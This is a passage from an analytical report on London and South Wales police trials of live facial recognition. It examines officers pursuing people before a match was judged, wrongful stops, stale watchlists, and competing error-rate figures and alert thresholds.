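Street officers were right in two of five cases, and the group in the van was right in six of 17. These proportions are similar, and there are too few cases to show that either group judged faces better.

In both correct street decisions, the system had matched the person more than once. Alert 11 was a double alert, in which the same image of the person set off the system twice. Alert 12 matched one person to two watchlist records, for two separate offences. The man the officer left the van to catch at Soho had also set off two alerts at about the same time. The repetition may have made officers surer of the match and quicker to move, which would give their haste in these three cases some basis beyond impatience, but the researchers do not say whether the officers noticed it.

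### How often it happened

Fussey and Murray do not say how many of the 26 attempted interventions began with officers setting off before a decision, so these incidents alone do not show that it was usual. This report's count, below, comes from sorting the cases in their tables and text by whether officers had started to pursue the person before those in the van had finished judging the match. Another reader might sort a few cases differently.

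| When the pursuit began | Alerts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the van had finished deciding | Soho, 18 December: 5. Romford, 31 January: 4. Romford, 14 February: 6, 12, 14 | 5 |
| Unclear | Soho, 18 December: 7, 8. Romford, 14 February: 7, 11, 16 | 5 |
| No sign of an early start | Soho, 17 December: 1, 2, 4. Romford, 31 January: 3, 5, 6, 7, 9. Romford, 14 February: 3, 4, 13. All five at Stratford | 16 |

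Alerts 7, 11 and 16 from 14 February are unclear for the reasons already given. The two from Soho are unclear because the table's wording doesn't reliably show whether officers decided before they moved. Both entries record that there was some deliberation but that officers thought the match credible enough to attempt an intervention, which sounds as if they decided first. But the table uses the same words for alert 5 at Soho and alert 4 at the first Romford deployment, and fuller notes show that officers moved before deciding in both cases.

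The Stratford count is also less certain than it looks. Fussey and Murray describe four of the five cases together, saying only that officers judged them credible, "sometimes immediately". If officers set off before a decision in any of those four, the account would not show it.

Officers therefore set off early in at least five of the 26 attempts (19%), and perhaps in ten (38%). "Often" is too strong for the trial as a whole, but it is fair for the last deployment, where officers set off early in between three and six of nine attempts.

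Officers who were in doubt may generally have set off before a decision was reached. In every pursuit where the record clearly shows that officers in the van were still undecided, someone had already set off. The tables don't count the alerts that officers debated and then dropped without sending anyone, so it isn't possible to work out how often doubt led to a pursuit.

Officers are said to have accepted 26 matches, but in at least five of those cases, and possibly seven, someone judging the match in the van decided against it or was leaning that way when a colleague made the stop. These matches were counted as accepted because somebody went after the person. Officers in the van were therefore more sceptical than the figure suggests, though their doubts sometimes came too late to make a difference.

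In Wales, Davies and colleagues do not report officers leaving a van in the middle of a disagreement. They do mention operators who sent a team out and then realised that the match was false, but they don't say whether the operators had reached a decision before sending the team. At the Joshua fight in October 2017, uniformed officers were waiting inside one van. Once the operators decided that a match looked right, the officers got out, stopped the person and made an arrest. Although the officers were close by, the operators still decided first, as intended, and it helped that they did so quickly.

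### Why there was so little time

During a live deployment, officers have to judge a match while the person is walking away, so they can't take as long as they need, as they could with a photograph at a desk. The time available depends first on where the intervention team is standing.

At Stratford the officers stood directly beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them. If a person walked at 1.4 metres a second, an ordinary pace for an adult, and the software issued its alert as they passed the camera, they would reach a team 5 metres further on in about 3.6 seconds. They would take about 29 seconds to reach a team 40 metres further on.

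In under four seconds, somebody has to notice the alert, compare two faces, decide whether they match and tell the team whom to look for. Half a minute is enough for a short discussion and a radio message, but it also gives the person time to turn into a shop or disappear behind other people. Fussey and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between keeping track of the person and having time for human judgement. They argue that when officers stand close to the cameras, the lack of time itself encourages them to intervene.

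Standing close did not guarantee that officers could stop someone as they passed. At the second Stratford deployment, the software wrongly matched a woman to someone wanted for firearms offences, and she walked past the team and into the shopping centre before officers could react. The centre's security cameras later picked her up, and officers checked her identity there. The team's close position had also left the control room without time to consider the match.

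Software delays reduce the time further. One researcher in Cardiff repeatedly saw the camera feed stutter for a second or two, which could use up half the time available at 5 metres. During the 90-second lag at the Champions League, a person would have walked about 126 metres at the same pace.

The radio repeatedly failed inside the van at two of the London deployments. The officer who accepted a wrong match almost instantly at Soho on 17 December 2018 was dealing with such a failure. When neither the radio nor the tablets worked, he leaned out of the van, tried the radio again, and then ran after the man himself. He had decided before he ran, so the count above does not treat this as an early start. But the failed equipment had used up time he might have spent looking at the pictures, and it meant that the officer who judged the match also made the stop.

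The device failures that hurried officers in the van did not always lead to worse decisions. On 14 February, an alert with a score of 0.83 did not reach the handheld devices, so an officer walked out of the van to tell the team, and they arrested the right person. Fussey and Murray think the broken devices probably prevented some stops at Soho, because street officers who could not see an alert could not act on it against the wishes of the officers in the van.

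Cameras that are good at capturing faces tend to be poor at capturing clothing and other details that help officers find someone in a crowd. On 18 December, the software matched a man whose face was at the very bottom of the picture, with his clothes out of frame. The handheld devices were not working, so the officers in the van could say little more than that he was in his twenties with blond hair. The intervention team could not find him in the pre-Christmas crowd in Leicester Square. He had earlier walked across the whole field of view, presumably showing his clothes, but the software had not matched him then.

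The woman officers lost at Romford on 31 January was wearing a black coat with a fur hood on the coldest day of the winter. In Cardiff, operators had to pick people out from crowds in red rugby jerseys. Once, the matched person there was riding a bicycle, but the camera had zoomed in too closely for the operators to see it, and they could not understand how he had vanished so fast.

When the description is poor, the officers who have seen the picture are tempted to leave before a decision is reached. They are the most likely to recognise the person, but they are also supposed to stay and judge the match. Handheld devices were a sensible answer because they gave the picture to the officers doing the searching. The trouble at Romford arose because the picture went out before the officers in the van had accepted the match.

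Alerts came in clusters. On 14 February, ten of the 15 alerts in the analysis came in the 72 minutes from 15:19 to 16:31, and four of the five street decisions were made in the same period. During these clusters, staff in the van could still be arguing over one person when the next walked past, as happened with alerts 6 and 7.

In Cardiff, the shortage was more often of officers on the street. At the boxing match, two vans received alerts at nearly the same time and the intervention teams could not deal with both. One operator there wanted officers to stop a woman and check her identity, but no team was available. At the Champions League and the Elvis festival, teams left their posts to help with other incidents, and sometimes the operators did not know where their team was or had none at all. Officers could not set off too early when no team was available, which may partly explain why the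 researchers in Wales reported no cases like those in Soho and Romford.

### The case for moving early, and the alternative

Fussey and Murray accept that sending a team out during deliberation may have made operational sense. It gave those in the van more "thinking time" and let the team start looking before the person was out of sight. If those in the van decide against the match while officers are still scanning the crowd, the search can end without the person being stopped or knowing about it.

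Their tables support this argument more strongly than their discussion suggests. Officers in the van hesitated, or had not finished deciding, in seven of the 26 pursuits. The team lost the person in four of these, the only four people the police failed to find in all six deployments. In the other three, an officer did not wait for the van's decision, and each pursuit ended in a stop. Two of the people stopped were wanted, and the third was the 14-year-old boy.

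Starting the search early was not enough by itself. In at least two of the four cases where the team lost the person, staff in the van had sent the team out before reaching a decision, with only a description to go on. In the three successful pursuits, an officer who had seen the pictures went straight after the person. For a commander who mainly wants to find wanted people, the lesson would be to get the picture to a nearby officer and let that officer go after the person.

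That lesson harms people whom the software has wrongly matched. Losing someone in a crowd may also do the police no harm. In two of the four cases where officers lost someone, the team in the van later decided that it had probably been the wrong person, and nobody knows whether the other two were correctly matched. Across the trial, most identity checks showed that the match was wrong, and officers were more likely to go after a matched person than to leave them alone. Fussey and Murray conclude from these two facts that the police should choose sites and place officers to give the team in the van as much time as possible to judge a match, even if this makes people harder to catch.

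At Romford, according to Fussey and colleagues, Met planners preferred a site where intervention teams were best placed to intercept people over the one with the most crime. The published accounts do not give the officers' distance from the cameras, so it is unclear whether staff in the van had more or less time to assess alerts than at Stratford.

Fussey and Murray also suggest that officers on the street could watch a person without stopping them while those in the van assess the match. Almost every alert in the trial led either to an attempted stop or to a decision that the match was not credible. They suggest that radio messages should make clear whether the street team is to keep the person in view or intervene. Officers could then set off at once, as they did at Romford, and still leave the decision to those in the van.

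Following the person while the van checks the match seems the best of the available options, but neither research team saw the police test it, and the trials suggest some difficulties. Officers would need two-way radios to hear when the van has rejected a match. The police would also need enough officers to follow one person while the next alert comes in, which the Met did not have at 15:28 on 14 February. Following would work better in a pedestrian street than beside the entrance to a shopping centre. A person who notices several officers following them may also find it almost as alarming as being questioned.

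A simpler change would have been to send alerts to the handheld devices only after staff in the van had accepted them. Officers would still have had a picture to search with, and the second check would have come after the first, as the Met intended. But they would have lost the seconds that staff took to decide, and judging by the seven doubtful pursuits, some wanted people would have got away.

Telling officers to wait might not have been enough without a technical change of this kind. After the last deployment, senior officers told the researchers they recognised the need to change how officers dealt with people in the street. More than one added that police culture made it hard for senior ranks to tell uniformed officers how to act there.

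## What happened when a matched person was stopped

The Met gave its officers a script for these stops. Briefers told them to say that the force was running facial recognition trials in the area, offer a leaflet, and explain that the person had set off an alert while passing through. The officer would then say "we are requesting your name so that we can verify your identity" and check whether the alert was accurate.

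The script did not mention the watchlist or tell people that the software had matched their face to a photograph of someone the police wanted, often for violence. It made the stop sound like a test of the equipment. That was partly true, since nobody yet knew whether the match was right, but anyone who gave their name and proved to be the wanted person could expect to be arrested.

The leaflet did not always give people the missing information. The Stratford version contained less about the purpose of the deployment and whom the police were looking for than the one the Met had used at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017. The Soho leaflets restored some of the detail, but at Romford officers went back to the Stratford version. Fussey and Murray report what officers heard at the briefings, but not how closely officers followed the script when they spoke to people they had stopped.

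### Proving who you were

If someone showed no identity document and refused the mobile fingerprint scanner, officers could arrest them and take them to a police station for more checks. At a Romford deployment, someone refused to give fingerprints in the street, but Fussey and Murray do not say whether officers arrested them.

The option of arrest is hard to reconcile with a script that only asks for a name. Police in England and Wales have no general power to make a passer-by identify themselves. To arrest someone, they normally need a warrant for that person or reasonable grounds to suspect them of an offence. When a matched person refused to give a name, the officers had an alert, which they had been told in briefings was not enough by itself, and an officer's view that two photographs looked alike, which in this trial was wrong more often than right. An innocent person who had no documents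 and objected to giving fingerprints risked being taken to the station over a mistake that a driving licence could have cleared up in the street.

Once officers knew a person's name, they could also look up everything else the police held about them. On 17 December 2018, the first alert of the day in Soho matched a man with a score of 0.55, right at the threshold. A fingerprint scan showed that he was not the person on the watchlist. It also led officers to find that he was wanted for an offence that would not have qualified him for the watchlist, and they arrested him.

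The police could reasonably call this a useful result because the man was wanted, but the software had no part in finding that out. Of the 14 wrongly matched people the police stopped, he is the only one recorded as wanted for anything, and random stops would also find a wanted person now and then. Fussey and Murray object that the Met had justified the deployment by the seriousness of the offences on its list, and that arrests for other matters could widen police powers without anyone deciding to.

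### Two wrong matches that caused complaints

At the first Stratford deployment, on 28 June 2018, other officers were running a separate operation in the same place with a knife arch, a walk-through metal detector. They thought one man reacted oddly to it, made him account for himself, and were satisfied that he had done nothing wrong. Minutes later he passed the cameras, and the software wrongly matched him to someone on the watchlist. The control room accepted the match, and he had to produce identification again.

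Campaign groups and national newspapers had reported the case before Fussey and Murray described it. Each stop was probably short, and each team had its own reason for making it. Nothing in the published account suggests that the second team knew about the first. If the two operations had been in radio contact, the control room might have heard that colleagues had just spoken to the man, but that would not have shown whether he was the person on the watchlist.

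The stop of a 14-year-old boy in school uniform at Romford on 14 February 2019 was much more serious. The alert scored only 0.56, and officers in the street acted on it before staff in the van had rejected it. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded him about 20 metres from the van and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed he was the wrong person. He was visibly distressed and intimidated. A woman then began shouting at the officers about how they were treating children.

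One of the Essex researchers saw this from close by and later watched video of it. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, had also seen footage and had spoken to the boy's mother, who was furious. Carlo's account is harsher in places. She spoke of four men, imagined being "dragged" aside by the wrists as he had been, and said the police had searched him. Fussey and Murray mention an identity check but no search.

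The published accounts do not settle whether officers searched the boy. The number of officers makes little difference, but a search would matter because police need legal grounds to search someone and not to ask for a name, and a wrong match at 0.56 would be a poor basis for a search. The accounts agree on the plain clothes, the boy's age and the hold on his wrists, which is enough to show that the stop was far from the polite request in the script. The Essex report does not include a police version of the stop.

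These cases may not be typical. They are known in detail because campaigners were there with cameras or a researcher was nearby. For most of the other wrong matches in London, the only recorded details are that officers stopped someone, checked their identity and found that the match was incorrect. Some of those encounters may have been courteous, and some may have gone badly without anyone recording it.

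### Right person, old information

Sometimes the software and the officers identified the right person, but the reason listed on the watchlist for stopping them no longer applied. The Met's own records were updated less often than the Police National Computer, the national record of arrests, charges and court decisions. Staff also put together the Soho watchlist nearly two weeks before using it.

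The Met had promised in its published data protection assessment, which set out the risks of handling people's information, that staff would review each watchlist no more than two days before a deployment. The version covering Soho repeated the promise, but the Met removed it before Romford. Fussey and Murray thought staff were very unlikely to be able to keep to it because of the work involved in assembling the lists.

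At 13:20 on the first day at Soho, the software matched a man listed in the Met's warrant database as wanted for serious violence. When officers stopped him, he said the courts had already dealt with that offence. They checked the Police National Computer and found he was now wanted for malicious communications, meaning threatening or abusive messages. They arrested him for that, although it probably would not have been serious enough to put him on the watchlist. Fussey and Murray's summary implies this happened to more than one person, but their case notes describe only him.

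The arresting officer later went to the van, looked at the two pictures and immediately decided that the software had matched the wrong man, even though the identity check had confirmed the match. Fussey and Murray think he would have been less likely to make the stop if he had been carrying a device that showed him the pictures.

The other case involved a 15-year-old boy at the first Romford deployment, on 31 January 2019. The software matched him at 14:30 with a score of 0.69, and officers stopped and questioned him. The match was correct, but his case had been closed after staff compiled the watchlist, so the police took no action. His entry stayed on the list, and at 15:48 he walked past the cameras and set off another alert. This time the officers knew they had already dealt with him and left him alone.

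Both count as correct matches in the Essex figures. More careful adjudication would not have prevented either stop, because an officer comparing two faces cannot see that a case is closed. A higher threshold would have helped the boy only if the Met had set it above 0.69. Preventing the stops required a fresh check of each person's record. Repeating that check by hand for more than 2,000 names would have been a lot of work, but officers could have checked only the names that came up in alerts with little work, if the officers in the van had time to do it before the team moved. At Soho, officers made the check after they had stopped the man.

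Some people on the lists may also not have had a warrant against them. At the second Stratford deployment and the last one at Romford, officers told the researchers that some entries came directly from the Met's crime reporting system, which contains unfiltered statements from victims and witnesses. Others in the force disputed this. At least once, officers who had brought local intelligence to the briefing asked for names to be added minutes before the cameras went on. If entries did come directly from the crime reporting system, an accurate match could have led officers to stop someone whom a witness had merely named.

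### Arrests after correct matches in London

Seven of the eight people whom the software correctly matched in London were arrested. They include the man at Soho wanted over the messages, and the man there whom an officer ran from the van to catch the next day. Two more were arrested at Romford on 31 January, after alerts 50 minutes apart, and three on 14 February. (The police made eight arrests on that first day at Romford, but the other six did not start with an alert from the van, and most of those were of people who had avoided the cameras.)

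Six of the 22 people stopped were, as far as the case notes show, still wanted for the reason that had put them on the list, not counting the 15-year-old and the man with the lesser offence. Fussey and Murray confirm that the deployments led directly to the arrest of people wanted for possessing weapons, at a time when killings with knives had reached their highest level since 1946. For the police, such arrests were the purpose of the operation, and it would be a mistake to judge the stops only by the ones that went wrong.

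The arrests are much harder to assess than the complaints. The published tables list the time, the score and the word "arrested", but not what each person was wanted for. The Essex researchers did not follow the cases to court, so it isn't known how many led to a charge or a conviction, or whether officers would soon have found the same people at home.

Deputy Assistant Commissioner Duncan Ball responded to the Essex report for the Met in a statement printed in The Register's *Metropolitan Police's facial recognition tech not only crap*. He complained of the report's "negative and unbalanced tone" and said that the deployments had succeeded in identifying wanted offenders, a claim the arrests support. He did not discuss the schoolboy or any other individual stop.

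### Stops in Wales

South Wales Police officers seem to have explained more. According to Davies and colleagues, an intervention team asked for the person's name, checked their identification, and then told them why they had been stopped, for what offence, and how the system had picked them out. Officers also showed people the screens in the van. Someone the software had wrongly matched could see their own picture beside the other person's, and officers thanked them for their time.

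The researchers found these encounters were almost always friendly. Some people joked about the likeness or agreed that there was one. Nobody refused to give a name or show identification while the researchers were watching, though Davies and colleagues expected someone would soon test whether the police had the power to insist. Showing people the match probably helped to calm them down, but it also meant showing a stranger the photograph of someone the police were looking for, a drawback the Cardiff report does not discuss.

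Operators told the researchers about two stops that had gone less well. In one, officers stopped a woman in her early twenties because the software had matched her to a woman of about 50, and she was upset at the comparison. The age gap should have been enough for staff in the van to reject the match. In the other, a man left after a wrong match and then came back, worried that he would be stopped repeatedly. His worry was reasonable, because at the autumn rugby matches the software wrongly matched five people three or more times each.

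The researchers saw neither of these encounters. The Cardiff report can establish little about stops because its observers spent most of their time with the operators. It does not give the total number of people stopped or how long the stops lasted, and it does not describe individual stops as the Essex report does. The force drew up protocols for dealing with people on each colour of watchlist at the Champions League, but the report does not give their requirements. The operators wanted to hear from the intervention teams what had happened, but often could not, so they lost the chance to learn from their mistakes.

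The Welsh arrests are better documented than the stops. Police made 18 arrests during the trial, 14 of them with the newer algorithm. One followed a violent offence at a nightclub in late 2017. Staff compared the face in the security footage with custody photographs and found a suspect, and a warrant was issued. In February the live system matched him as he walked down Queen Street in central Cardiff, and police arrested him.

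At the Kasabian concert in December 2017, the watchlist held people known to police forces around the country for stealing phones and picking pockets. Officers ordered two of them to leave the venue on the basis of a match, without arresting them. They arrested a third for going equipped to steal, after a search found that he was wearing a women's swimsuit, which pickpockets use to hold stolen phones. By the next day nobody had reported a missing phone, compared with more than 20 at earlier concerts. The comparison rests on a single night, and the arena, a partner in the scheme, published the figures.

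## What became of the alerts, counted

The software produced 46 alerts at the six London deployments that Fussey observed. Fussey and Murray left four out of their analysis. Of the remaining 42, officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the person in the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22. Identity checks showed that 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

| Deployment | Alerts | Left out | Analysed | Rejected | Acted on | Lost | Stopped | Wrong person | Right person |
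|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 16 | 1 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
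| Total | 46 | 4 | 42 | 16 | 26 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 8 |

Three of the four alerts left out came before an intervention team was in place, one at Stratford and one on each day at Romford. The fourth was the second alert for the 15-year-old boy at Romford, whom officers had already stopped that afternoon. Fussey and Murray mention only the three early alerts in their main text, which would leave 43, and explain the boy's case in a note to their tables.

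### Why the joint article has 43 alerts

Fussey and colleagues list nine alerts for 31 January instead of eight because they include the boy's second alert. Their table therefore totals 43 alerts. Officers accepted 27 of the 43, and nine of the 43 were correct. Elsewhere in the article they use the older figures, 26 accepted out of 42.

Both counts are defensible. The software recognised the boy correctly twice, so a test of the software should include both alerts. Police stopped him only after the first, so a study of how officers responded to alerts can reasonably leave out the second.

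The number of alerts also depends on how the Met counted double ones. It counted one alert when a person set off two at about the same time for the same watchlist entry, or matched two entries for the same wanted person. By that rule, a passer-by who matched two different wanted people should have counted as two alerts. But when a passer-by at Romford matched two watchlist images at 15:19 on 14 February, the Met counted one, and Fussey and Murray used that count. If the images showed different people, as the note on counting implies, at least one match must have been wrong, although nobody checked. Counting every alert separately would give a total of at least 50.

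The Met's four earlier deployments produced another 104 alerts, 96 of them at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival. Fussey and Murray had the Met's totals for these events but did not report what officers did with the alerts.

Met planners argued that a longer watchlist would produce more matches, and several times gave this as a reason to add names. Fussey and Murray found no clear relationship. The same list of 2,226 people produced five alerts one day in Soho and nine the next, and a list of only 528 produced the 96 alerts at the Carnival. But the four deployments with about 2,000 names or more averaged ten alerts each, while the two at Stratford, with fewer than 500, averaged three. The planners may have been partly right about the number of alerts, but the extra alerts were not necessarily correct, and these figures don't account for crowd size or how long the cameras ran.

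### Were 81% of the people flagged innocent?

When the Essex report came out in July 2019, Sky News ran the headline "81% of 'suspects' flagged by Met's police facial recognition technology innocent", which Big Brother Watch's *Sky News & others* (2019) reproduced. Guy Davies (2019) of ABC News made the same claim in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, as did Thompson (2019) in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, for the trade publication Police Professional.

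The 81% figure counts the 34 of 42 alerts that nobody verified as correct. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 34 were wrong. Officers rejected 16 of the other 20 and lost the person in four, so nobody checked those identities. Identity checks therefore proved 33% of the 42 alerts wrong and 19% right, and left 48% unresolved. Fussey and Murray warned in a note against reading their figures to mean that the software was right only eight times.

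The true share of wrong matches could therefore be between 33% and 81%, but was probably towards the top of that range. Three of the rejected matches paired people of different sexes or ethnicities. At Soho and Romford, 18 of the 20 unchecked alerts scored below 0.60, and when officers checked alerts with scores that low, eight out of ten were wrong. If the 20 unchecked matches were wrong at the same rate, 30 of all 42 matches (71%) were wrong. The real figure may be higher, since officers presumably rejected the least convincing pairs.

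An alert concerns who someone is, not what they have done, so "innocent" is also the wrong word. The software wrongly matched a man at Soho who turned out to be wanted for something else, and it correctly matched the boy at Romford, whose case was closed.

Thompson also wrote that the system regularly misidentified people "who were then wrongly stopped". That happened to 14 people, nearly two-thirds of those the police stopped because of an alert, and this proportion is the better basis for a headline. Both articles say the Met commissioned the research, at least in part, but the Economic and Social Research Council paid for it.

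### What the officers' judgement added

Eight of the 42 alerts (19%) later proved correct. Officers acted on 26 alerts, including all eight correct ones (31%), and stopped 22 people, of whom eight (36%) were the right person. The rise from 31% to 36% happened because four people were lost in the crowd, not because of officers' judgement.

The officers' main contribution was to avoid 16 attempted stops. Without their check, police would have tried to stop everyone the software flagged, and on the available evidence, most of those 16 people had been misidentified.

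Nobody checked the matches that officers rejected, so it is unknown how many wanted people they let go. The same eight correct matches are therefore counted before and after adjudication. If six of the 16 rejected matches had also been correct, 14 of the original 42 would have been right (33%), and the officers' selection would have barely improved accuracy. Six is unlikely, given how obviously wrong some of the rejected pairs were, but even two would reduce the apparent gain.

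### What a higher threshold would have done

Fussey and Murray give the similarity score of every alert at Soho and Romford, but not at Stratford. Officers completed 17 stops at Soho and Romford, and these were the scores:

- Right person: 0.56, 0.56, 0.61, 0.61, 0.63, 0.68, 0.69 and 0.83.
- Wrong person: 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.56, 0.57, 0.57, 0.58, 0.59 and 0.60.

No wrong stop came from an alert above 0.60. The next table shows which of the 37 alerts analysed at these four deployments would have remained if the Met had set a higher threshold. Where one person set off two alerts, the table uses the higher score.

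| Lowest score that triggers an alert | Alerts | Right person stopped | Wrong person stopped | Rejected or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (the Met's setting) | 37 | 8 | 9 | 20 |
| 0.57 | 20 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.59 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.62 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold just above 0.60 would have kept six of the eight correct matches and prevented all nine wrong stops, including that of the 14-year-old schoolboy. Officers would have had seven alerts instead of 37 to judge over four days.

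The higher threshold would also have reduced the number of people arrested after alerts at Soho and Romford from eight to five. The three people not arrested would have been the two correctly matched at 0.56 and the man at Soho who was wrongly matched but wanted for something else. As far as the case notes show, only one of the three, arrested at Romford on 14 February, was still wanted for the offence on the watchlist. On these figures, the Met would have made three fewer arrests and avoided nine wrong stops.

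The officers were less accurate than a rule based only on the score would have been. They chose to act on 21 of the same 37 alerts, and eight proved correct. The rule, which ignores the pictures, would have picked seven, of which at least six were correct.

But the calculation uses very few cases, and anyone choosing a threshold after seeing the results can find one that fits them well. Two correct matches scored 0.61 and one wrong match scored 0.60, so the result depends on a difference of 0.01. A threshold of 0.62 would have excluded half of the correct matches. Even if the software were right only 61% of the time at scores above 0.60, six stops out of six would be correct about one time in 20.

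The figures leave out the five wrong stops at Stratford, and some of those alerts may have scored above 0.60. They also leave out any wanted person who scored below 0.55 and walked past without an alert. It would have been sensible for the Met to run the same comparison on many more alerts before choosing a setting.

### The Welsh totals

Davies and colleagues counted the Welsh alerts separately for the two versions of the software.

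| | Older algorithm | Newer algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,710 | 146 |
| Accepted by operators | 94 (3%) | 38 (26%) |
| Rejected by operators | 1,962 (72%) | 72 (49%) |
| No clear decision recorded | 654 (24%) | 36 (25%) |
| Arrests | 4 | 14 |

About a quarter of the alerts in each column have no clear decision. With the older algorithm, nearly all of these came from the Champions League week, and 157 were for police staff on the blue test list. With the newer one, 30 of the 36 came from the autumn rugby matches. For 20 of those 30, the operators wrote nothing in the logbook. South Wales Police then introduced logbooks designed for facial recognition, and at the Six Nations only four of 48 alerts had no decision.

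Operators accepted 3% of alerts with the older algorithm and 26% with the newer one, or 5% and 35% if alerts without a decision are left out. The improvement is too large to be explained by gaps in the logbooks, but the newer algorithm may not account for all of it, because the force had also raised the threshold and improved its watchlist pictures.

Davies and colleagues also give a total of 2,900 alerts, 44 more than the two columns add up to. The joint article's figures for each event show where the difference comes from.

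| Event | Algorithm | Alerts | Accepted | In the totals by algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League | Older | 2,632 | 78 | Yes |
| Elvis festival | Older | 18 | 11 | Yes |
| Cardiff operation, October | Older | 20 | 9 | No |
| Joshua boxing match | Mostly older | 60 | 5 | Yes |
| Autumn rugby | Newer | 91 | 13 | Yes |
| Kasabian concert | Newer | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| Liam Gallagher concert | Newer | 6 | 6 | No |
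| Cardiff operation, December | Newer | 10 | 8 | No |
| Swansea operation, December | Newer | 3 | 3 | No |
| Royal visit | Newer | 0 | 0 | No |
| Six Nations rugby | Newer | 48 | 22 | Yes |
| Stereophonics concert | Newer | 5 | 0 | No |

The five smaller deployments marked "No" that had any alerts account for exactly 44. Davies and colleagues summarised only events with complete data, which is probably why they left these out.

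Other discrepancies are harder to resolve. Davies and colleagues say the 2,900 includes every alert for police staff on the blue list. But the event figures that add up to 2,900 leave out 28 blue-list alerts at the boxing and the rugby, so the full total should be at least 2,928. Davies and colleagues also give 144 accepted alerts overall, but the event figures add up to 158.

South Wales Police had slightly different numbers again. The force counted 51 alerts at the boxing instead of 60, and 79 at the autumn rugby instead of 91, because an officer had been placed on the amber watchlist to test the mobile app. At the Six Nations it counted one more than the researchers, who seem to have lost an alert when the data was transferred. These differences hardly affect the conclusions.

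Two of the published figures are misleading. Davies and colleagues report 2,755 "false positives", but operators recorded rejecting only about 2,050 alerts. Counting the other 700 or so as wrong repeats the error in the 81% headline and makes the software look worse than the evidence supports. The 14 arrests with the newer algorithm are also given as 10% of its 146 alerts, but four of them came from the December operations in Cardiff and Swansea, whose alerts are not included in the 146. The correct figure is ten out of 146, or 7%.

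Davies and colleagues' best-known result is that "true positives", meaning alerts that operators accepted, rose from 3% of alerts at the Champions League to 46% at the Six Nations. By the London standard, only five of the 48 Six Nations alerts (10%) were verified as correct. That figure would rise to at most 31% if all ten accepted matches with unclear outcomes were also correct. The London figure of 19% lies between these two, so there is no good evidence that the Welsh system was more accurate than the London one by then.

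### The Met's objection in July 2019

The Met's deputy assistant commissioner, Duncan Ball, had called the Essex report unbalanced. According to Thompson, the force preferred to measure errors against all the faces the system had processed, which gave an error rate of 0.1% for the six deployments.

The London results can produce at least five different error rates:

| Errors | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
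| 16 alerts that officers rejected (the Welsh definition) | 42 alerts | 38% |
| 14 people shown to be wrongly matched | 42 alerts | 33% |
| 14 people shown to be wrongly matched | 22 people stopped | 64% |
| 34 alerts not verified as correct | 42 alerts | 81% |
| Errors as the Met counted them | All faces processed | 0.1% |

The Met's rate is so low because most people who pass a camera never set off an alert. Thompson does not give the number of faces or say which alerts the Met treated as errors. A rate of 0.1% implies about 34,000 faces if the Met counted all 34 unverified alerts as errors, or about 14,000 if it counted only the 14 people shown to be wrongly matched. It is also unclear whether someone scanned several times counted as one face or several.

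South Wales Police wanted a similar figure. NEC built the force a counter called Flow, which recorded how many faces the software compared with the watchlist. The force ran it in one van at two of the autumn rugby matches.

Measuring errors per face is a legitimate method that specialists use. Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met* reports that a later National Physical Laboratory test found a false match rate of 0.017% at a threshold of 0.6. This kind of rate measures how likely the system is to pick out a passer-by by mistake, but an officer can't use it to judge how far to trust an alert. With 34,000 faces, the Met's error rate would have been only about 0.1% even if all 42 alerts had been wrong.

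Big Brother Watch accused the police of trying to "spin stats" to hide how inaccurate the system was. But it had also chosen a measure that suited its own case when it claimed in 2018 that 98% of police facial recognition matches nationally were wrong. Fussey and Murray thought this figure came from comparing the number of alerts with the number of people whose identity the police had confirmed, which would count every unchecked alert as an error.

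Ball also told ABC News that a human had always made the final decision to approach someone. The Essex evidence supports him, since officers dropped 16 alerts without approaching anyone. But if officers made the final decision, the 14 wrong stops were their mistakes as well as the software's. Fussey and Murray had argued that any false positive rate should account for how unreliable the officers' judgement was, and the Met's 0.1% does not.

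The researchers had already largely answered the Met's argument. In their report, they describe the choice between counting errors per alert and per face, but say that settling it was beyond the scope of the study. They relied instead on the identity checks. In a statement printed in Professional Security's *Police live facial recognition queried*, Fussey defended the research as based on detailed engagement with the Met's processes and said the use of the technology deserved scrutiny.

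## Whether an alert became a new kind of suspicion

Fussey and colleagues thought error rates, the main subject of public argument in 2019, could explain little about police work because they leave out how an officer came to suspect one passer-by and not another. In the joint article they ask how LFR changed suspicion, setting aside whether the police ought to use it at all. They conclude that the software now flags someone first, and the officer then decides what to make of the alert.

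### How officers chose whom to suspect

The argument starts from police research of the 1960s and 1970s. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick concluded in 1966 that officers on the street nearly always decided for themselves when, how, why and against whom to enforce the criminal law. An officer who finds two men fighting outside a pub can arrest both, arrest one or send them home. Researchers call this freedom "discretion".

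Kenneth Culp Davis, a legal scholar writing in 1971, worried mainly about the injustices that discretion caused. Fussey and colleagues instead use his work to argue that rules meant to limit officers also give them new choices. If a rule restricts a watchlist to people wanted for serious crimes, somebody still has to decide which crimes are serious. According to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*, Lindsey Chiswick, then the Met's director of intelligence, told a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that this depended on the context, and that prolific shoplifting would be serious for the shops concerned.

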